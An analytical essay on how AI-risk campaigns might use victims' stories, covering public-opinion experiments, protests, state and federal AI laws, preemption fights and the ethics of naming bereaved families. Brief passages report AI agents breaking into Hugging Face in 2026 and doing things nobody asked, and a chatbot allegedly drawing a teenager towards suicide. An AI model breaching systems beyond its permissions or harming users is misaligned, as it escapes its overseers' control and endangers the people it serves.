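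Signing a petition also takes very little effort. In February 2026, about 300 people came to a London protest by PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk. It was the group's largest protest so far. At around the same time, a petition against a proposed data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. These numbers don't prove that extinction risk fails to mobilise people, as is sometimes claimed, because one counts protesters and the other counts signatures. The Pennsylvania residents also had a particular building to oppose and a local authority that could stop it.

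### When jobs become political

One large experiment casts doubt on whether messages about jobs move the public. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They showed some participants competing political accounts of how AI and automation will affect the economy, then tracked whether participants signed petitions on Change.org.

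Most people knew little about AI but were pessimistic about jobs and wanted governments to act. The political accounts shifted their views on policy in the expected directions but made them less likely to take part in the petitions. Support fell especially for the more extreme petitions, which also left people less polarised. Battiston and colleagues think this may explain why politicians have been slow to take up AI as an issue.

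This does not directly contradict the American ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues compared jobs with other themes, whereas Battiston and colleagues compared ways of talking about the economy. People may worry about their jobs more than about anything else AI might do, yet lose interest when a message about jobs becomes political. But a campaign about jobs can hardly stay out of politics for long, because somebody will ask who should pay for retraining or whether to tax the companies that profit. A campaign about a dead child can stay out of politics for longer, as Garcia and Raine did at a hearing chaired by a Republican.

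### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

People who work on present-day AI harms, such as bias and misinformation, have often complained that warnings of extinction distract the public from these harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

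One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing quality similar across groups. All participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also judged how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be.

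The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with reading nothing, in points on the scale shown. "Not significant" means not significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three experiments. Without that correction, three or four hypotheses would probably have looked true by chance even if all were false.

| Judgement | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
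|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not compared | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not compared | +0.12, not significant |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Immediate harm would be serious (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and did not consistently reduce their concern about anything else. The only evidence of such a reduction was a fall of 0.42 in how serious people thought immediate harms would be, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More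 Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said public debate should not treat the two as alternatives.

These experiments answer only part of the complaint. A participant who has just read about extinction can still rate bias as a serious concern, but the critics were often worried about newspaper front pages and Senate committee calendars, where space is more limited. An editor who runs a story about superintelligence may well drop one about a faulty hiring system, even though her readers could care about both.

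The finding that extinction headlines leave concern about bias intact does not show that headlines about bias make anyone more afraid of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested for that effect, because one group read only about immediate harms and still judged existential ones, but their article does not report such a test. The data are public, so anyone could run one. There is already reason to doubt the effect, because the answers fell into two separate clusters, and the people who were very worried about present harms were not simply the same people who worried about extinction.

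The experiments also ended four months before Sewell Setzer's death became national news. They covered present-day harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses, whose victims the public could seldom name.

### An audience that came to hear about extinction

Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13. Audience members filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched 89 people's answers from the two surveys.

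Survey respondents estimated, before and after the talk, the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent bracket to the 60 to 80 per cent bracket, but this overstates the change because the brackets were wide. The average rose from about 50 to 57 per cent. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one. The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

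When researchers put a similar question to AI experts in 2023, the median answer was 5 per cent. Soares's audience was very unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and before he spoke, 93 per cent of them agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

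There was also no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a sympathetic room or wanting to agree with a speaker who had just answered questions. Forty people filled in the first survey but not the second, and those who were unconvinced may have been less likely to stay and complete it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, but one of the two was evaluating his own talk.

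The Harvard result still deserves some weight as a contrast, because the American ranking described extinction in a single sentence, and a claim that most people find strange may need more than that. Soares had an hour, including questions. But the British participants also had time to read about extinction, and it still came last. Most likely, a long argument can persuade people who are willing to listen, which makes it useful for recruiting activists or briefing a legislator, but much less useful for reaching people who have not asked to hear about AI.

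### Children as a theme and a child with a name

The American researchers tested children's safety as a theme, so the success of those messages doesn't necessarily support the argument about identified victims. A grandmother who picks a sentence about children's safety may be thinking of her own grandson, who hasn't been harmed. That would be the personal connection that Trippenbach and colleagues emphasise, and it requires no victim. But people in the focus groups repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, so the theme may have scored well because respondents already had the boys' deaths in mind. The ranking doesn't show which explanation is right. A group that accepted the first would talk to parents about their own families, while a group that accepted the second would look for more people like Garcia.

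To isolate the effect of an identifiable victim, researchers would have to hold the harm constant. One group might read about a named boy who died after months of conversation with a chatbot, and another about the number of teenagers who tell chatbots that they feel suicidal. Both groups would then be offered the same petition to sign. None of the tests by Trippenbach, Social Change Lab, Battiston or Hoes and Gilardi did this. The study led by Tabi Ward, which used an invented victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, comes closest. The forum post about it advises people to make AI risks vivid, but storytelling did poorly in the American ranking. The advice and the ranking are compatible if a story needs more than a sentence to work.

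If naming a victim has as small an effect in AI messages as it did in the pooled donation experiments, an experiment with a named boy would need nearly four times as many people in each group as the British trial probably had.

Search records are rougher evidence about real victims. Trippenbach and colleagues compared how often people worldwide searched Google for certain phrases between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much further, with peaks after news of the deaths of a Belgian man in April 2023, Sewell Setzer in October 2024 and Adam Raine in August 2025.

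Particular deaths drew far more attention than the experts' warning, but it's less clear that they made people want new laws. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, so the first two deaths seem to have had no such effect. The increase after the third may have come partly from news of the family's lawsuit. People who search for "AI suicide" may also be worried parents, reporters or people in distress, who aren't necessarily looking for a cause to join.

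The news also affects the test results. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their survey two months after the Raine case became public, when a sentence about children and AI would have reminded many people of it. In the British trial, anger about child safety surged in participants' written comments during the week people were using the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real women and children. Both tests took place before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Respondents who ranked loss of control last had only films and predictions to base their judgment on. If somebody repeated the rankings now, extinction might still come last, since nobody died in the breach, but messages about AI systems escaping control could rank higher than they did in 2025.

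## Whether concern for present-day victims carries over to catastrophic AI risk

Soon after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, Nate Soares used the case to argue for a worldwide ban on work towards superintelligence. In Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert* (2025), he pointed out that OpenAI had not wanted ChatGPT to draw a teenager towards suicide, and said the case illustrated "the seed of a problem" that would become catastrophic in smarter systems. He argued that developers aim at one behaviour and get a slightly different one, which might lead to one person's death if the system is a chatbot and to everyone's if it is more capable than people at everything.

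Soares's argument relies heavily on Adam's case. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged many of Adam's messages, and the company started adding safeguards for under-18s after the lawsuit, so a sceptic can say that it knew how to do better and hadn't bothered. Soares could reply that engineers who add a safeguard after each failure don't really control the system, and that nobody would get a second try with a superintelligent one. That is a serious argument, but a listener has to accept much of his theory before Adam's death counts as evidence for it. The agent break-ins of 2026 fit the theory better, because the agents did things nobody had asked them to do, but those incidents had no victim like Adam.

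### Rules that could serve both purposes

Trippenbach and colleagues propose a slower route that doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence. They expect anger about present harms to produce laws, some of which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They list testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm, and transparency rules with protection for whistleblowers. An auditor with access to a company's records could check this year how its chatbot treats suicidal teenagers and next year whether its models help people make nerve agents, even if the voters who demanded the first check had never thought about the second.

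Environmental policy has been proposed as a model for how concern for present-day victims might carry over to catastrophic AI risk, because separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one agenda. The comparison is meant as a heuristic, not a prediction. Britain offers a partial precedent. Molly Russell died in 2017, aged fourteen, after seeing a lot of self-harm material online, and her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act of 2023. The government has since extended the law to AI chatbots, so it now covers a second kind of harm, but both kinds are harms to people using a product. The law would do little about a dangerous model that a company ran only internally.

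Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that campaigns could stall at "shallow interventions, such as age restrictions on chatbots". The GUARD Act is largely an age restriction. The KIDS Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Leaders Reach Deal on Kids Online Safety Package* (2026), would make chatbots disclose that they are AI, give crisis line details when users mention suicide, and suggest a break after three hours. It would also require policies against promoting things like drugs and gambling to minors. These rules are sensible for chatbots, but they don't give anyone the power to inspect a model.

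Frontier AI laws cover the developers of the most powerful models, regardless of who uses them. California passed one in 2025, New York's governor signed another that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with almost no votes against. The table compares these laws with the chatbot measures.

| | GUARD Act and KIDS Act chatbot rules | California's chatbot law | Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois |
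|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test before release | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, in Illinois only |
| Lawsuits by people harmed | No | Yes | Not in California or New York |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | No | Yes, in California |
| Published safety plan | No | For users with suicidal thoughts | For catastrophic risks |
| Incident reports | No | Yearly figures on crisis referrals | Yes |

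Measures that address harm to present-day victims overlap only slightly with those that would reduce catastrophic AI risk. KOSA would help a little, because the Senate bill, as reintroduced, requires large platforms to publish yearly reports based on independent audits. Bereaved families have pursued liability harder than any other measure, and it could in principle make a company careful about every kind of harm. But a lawsuit requires that someone has already been hurt, and courts may not survive the worst outcomes.

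The definitions also separate the two kinds of law. A federal draft from June 2026 defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the harm had to come from help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, or harmful action by an AI system without meaningful human oversight. Adam Raine's death falls far outside this definition. Likewise, the GUARD Act would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because no child was talking to them.

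Different people also campaigned for the two kinds of law. Megan Garcia spoke in support of California's chatbot law. Encode was among the groups behind the state's frontier law, and Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists supported New York's. California's governor signed both of his state's laws in the same autumn, a year after he had vetoed a stricter bill on catastrophic harm. The new frontier law was much milder and built on the work of a panel of experts he had appointed. That is probably enough to explain why he signed it, even without the chatbot deaths that had become public since the veto.

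In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that covered both child protection and public safety. It would have required the largest developers to publish a public safety plan, and a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their popular chatbots. It would also have required them to report safety incidents to the state and allowed whistleblowers to sue. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The child protection provisions did not save the rest of the bill. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by more than two to one.

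### The case for keeping the causes apart

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht doubts that measures like audits would ever draw a crowd. He writes that transparency and whistleblower protection are useful, but that they are too small in scale and don't sound rousing enough to rally people. If he is right, Trippenbach and colleagues' plan has a problem, because the demands that carry over best from present-day harms to catastrophic risk are also the least likely to mobilise people.

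Leicht's main fear is capture. He expects people with simpler complaints about technology companies to take over the movement, and politicians to satisfy them with laws that do nothing about catastrophe. People join a movement because of vague ideas and particular demands, and they tend to see a change in the demands as betrayal. But experts on AI keep changing their minds about what would help. A movement built a few years ago around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed amount of computing power, would now be asking for something unworkable. Its members also cannot see whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits and still count the dead each year, whereas nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

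Leicht also thinks that organising support can make it less convincing. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. He believes they did so because opposition from the populist right, led by Steve Bannon and Senator Blackburn, looked genuine. If donors worried about AI safety had been paying to build that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as manufactured.

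Leicht accepts work on present-day harms but prefers that separate organisations do it, each speaking for a group it can credibly represent, such as young people, artists or workers. He praises Encode for combining youth advocacy with legislation against sexual images of children. Encode also worked on California's frontier AI law, and a legislator who knew the group from the first issue may have been readier to listen on the second. Any such carry-over would come from the organisation's reputation rather than from public sympathy.

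Some people who fear superintelligence have a different objection. They think the policies that would help are drastic, such as an international pause or tight limits on who may own AI chips, and that no politician will support them without understanding what companies are trying to build. Audiences already tend to picture a better chatbot when they hear "superintelligence", and talking about chatbots and teenagers could reinforce this. They add that halting development would also prevent many smaller harms, but that fixing every smaller harm would not remove the catastrophic risk.

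Campaigners who want a broad coalition mostly answer with an argument about political power. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. He thinks a cause should put the people most affected at its centre because they will fight hardest. John Sherman, who cares mainly about extinction, talks of taking "side roads" to that issue and says colleagues who refuse to take them are stuck.

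The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used to argue that talk of extinction distracted from present harms, but has since said he was wrong. He had worried about its effect on coalitions as well as on individual opinions. He now thinks that since Biden's 2023 executive order, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other even while refusing to cooperate.

These replies give good reasons to think that allies bring strength, but fewer reasons why the allies would use it against catastrophic risk. McCoy answers that job losses and surveillance have the same underlying cause, unaccountable companies with too much power. But a person could agree with him about the companies and be content to see them taxed, broken up or taken into public ownership, none of which would make a powerful model safe.

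There is more evidence for Leicht's worry that a movement's worst moments will damage respectable organisations. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words. In April 2026 police arrested a twenty-year-old over a firebomb thrown at Sam Altman's house. The suspect had reportedly written about existential risk and posted in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. But both incidents involved people preoccupied with extinction, so keeping parents and workers out of the movement would not have prevented them.

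### Neighbours of data centres

Far more people have become activists over data centres than over the risk of extinction. A protest in San Francisco in March 2026, at which Soares spoke, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. By one count, more than 800 local groups in 49 states opposed data centres by that spring. They had stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The small-town petition in Pennsylvania also ended the project it opposed.

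People who live near data centres have most of the advantages that Jenni and Loewenstein found in identified victims. They are particular people who hear a hum outside their windows and pay higher electricity bills, and there is an obvious company to blame. They also live in both parties' districts and have planning boards that can reject a project. Nobody has similar authority to block a training run, which helps explain why protests outside AI companies' offices have achieved so little.

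Neighbours who block data centres could reduce catastrophic risk without meaning to. Developers need enormous computing power to train a frontier model, so enough refused permits might slow them down. But a company refused in one county usually applies in another, or abroad. Neighbours also have no particular reason to care what the computers are for, and most would be satisfied if the company paid for its own power, used less water and built somewhere else. A company racing towards superintelligence can afford to do all of this.

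The subjects may be merging politically. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that month said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, thinks voters increasingly see AI, surveillance and data centres as one issue. The poll question combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how many of those voters cared about anything beyond local infrastructure.

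### Workers who have lost jobs

An AI-generated picture that circulated with coverage of the San Francisco protest showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". According to Transformer, the real signs were more obscure, and one expressed a wish for the companies' chips to shatter. Many people expect displaced workers to be allies at such a protest, but so far hardly any have appeared.

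Part of the reason may be that they are harder to identify than the workers whom opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement could point to. Research cited by Trippenbach and colleagues suggests that AI is affecting entry-level work first, and firms that adopt it have reportedly cut junior hiring by about 13 per cent. A graduate who was never hired can't know whether AI was the cause. She is a statistical victim even after the harm has happened, like the patients in Schelling's hospitals. A laid-off worker can at least name an employer, but the employer may be blaming AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway.

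Unlike bereaved parents, workers have unions, whose members, money and long experience of lobbying would greatly help any campaign. But the measures unions might seek from lawmakers, such as retraining, income support or a say over how employers use AI, would help displaced clerks without stopping anybody from building a dangerous system. A pause in development would serve both purposes, though it would be a strange demand from the many workers who use AI every day and like it. Leicht also expects job losses to split politicians, and Battiston and colleagues' petition experiment gives some support to campaigners' fear that political arguments about jobs put people off.

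### Which state laws federal officials would override

Federal officials have spent more than a year trying to override state AI laws. Technology companies say fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small firms. Their opponents say the states have acted only because Congress hasn't.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Blackburn had negotiated an exemption for child-safety laws, then decided it was too weak and opposed the whole ban. A second attempt to pass a ban, through the annual defence bill, also failed. These defeats are probably the clearest example so far of concern for present-day victims carrying over to catastrophic risk. Senators who were worried about children kept the states free to legislate on everything else, and California passed its frontier AI law within months.

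Nearly all later proposals to override state AI laws have exempted child safety. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a national law that would override state laws, with a few exceptions. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* quotes the exceptions, which include "child safety protections" and data centre infrastructure but not catastrophic risk. The White House's March 2026 framework for Congress would also let states protect children and consumers and keep their zoning laws, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. The exemptions covered children and people living near data centres, who face harms that are easy to picture.

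| Proposal | State child-safety laws | State frontier laws | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, 2025 | Exemption offered, then rejected as too weak | Blocked | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Exempt from the proposed national law | Not exempt | In force, but cannot itself repeal state laws |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Exempt | Not exempt | Recommendation to Congress |
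| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Exempt | Replaced by federal duties | In committee |
| Rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Exempt | Stricter ones survive | Outline only |

The exemption in the executive order only limits what the President will ask Congress for. It doesn't cover two other steps in the order, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. The order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns for children's safety, asked its supporters to write to the Justice Department despite the exemption.

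The FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would replace some state protections against catastrophe with federal ones. Developers of the largest models would have to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. States could no longer add duties on those three subjects but could still protect minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Someone who fears catastrophe might welcome this exchange, since the independent review would apply in every state. But Congress could later weaken the federal duties, and there would be no state laws to fall back on.

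Bereaved parents had a good reason to oppose the early proposals to override state AI laws, which threatened the state laws they were working for. If they trusted a child-safety exemption, they would no longer have that reason, and the frontier laws would lose some of their most effective defenders. The White House has gone further and tried to trade the child-safety legislation that parents want for the override. After the first two attempts failed, officials and House Republicans planned to attach the override to a package of children's safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. In June 2026, the administration was offering Congress KOSA and national age checks in return for blocking state AI laws, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). It would be understandable if a parent who had worked for KOSA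 for four years accepted this trade.

The deal had not gone through by early December 2026. House negotiators had scaled back the override in the KIDS Act before the House passed it. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that neither Fiefia nor Butler, speaking on a panel on 1 December, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which covered both children's safety and catastrophic risk, but he said that states should keep authority over children's safety while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

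### What campaigners owe the families

A lawsuit makes the facts of a death public, and nobody needs the parents' permission to discuss them. Using the death to promote a cause is different, because listeners will assume that the family agrees. A group campaigning against superintelligence could put the Raines in the position of Rob Tibbetts, who had to object publicly to politicians' use of his daughter's death.

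Garcia and Matthew Raine spoke to senators about chatbots and children, not extinction, but some of what they and their lawyers have said also applies to wider risks. Raine told senators that on the day Adam died, Sam Altman had spoken in favour of releasing AI systems to the world and learning from feedback while the stakes were relatively low. "Low stakes for who?" Raine asked. The family's lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into about a week to launch a model before Google did. People who fear catastrophe also complain that companies are racing each other, and they can quote the Raines on this without misrepresenting them.

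Soares's use of the case is harder to reconcile with the lawsuit, in which the family's lawyers call Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They want a jury to believe that OpenAI could have built a safer chatbot and chose not to, while Soares is trying to convince the public that developers can't reliably get the behaviour they intend. Both could be true, since a company may choose to sell a product it does not fully control. But a campaigner who says only that nobody can control AI gives OpenAI something close to an excuse.

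Whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death is also still in dispute, and campaigners who present it as settled risk losing the argument about superintelligence if a jury disagrees. Opponents could then say that the warnings had rested on a mistake. That reasoning would be wrong, but it would be effective in an advertisement.

In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) argues that people who have been harmed should help to design AI systems, with "appropriate compensation and authority" for their expertise. She worked on safety at TikTok and, like Soares, thinks present harms are probably early signs of worse ones. The same standard would suit campaigns that use victims' stories. The victims in MADD chose when to speak and later led the organisation, so they had some say over how it used their stories. A group that wants to name Adam Raine in an appeal about extinction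 would have to ask his parents first and leave him out if they said no.
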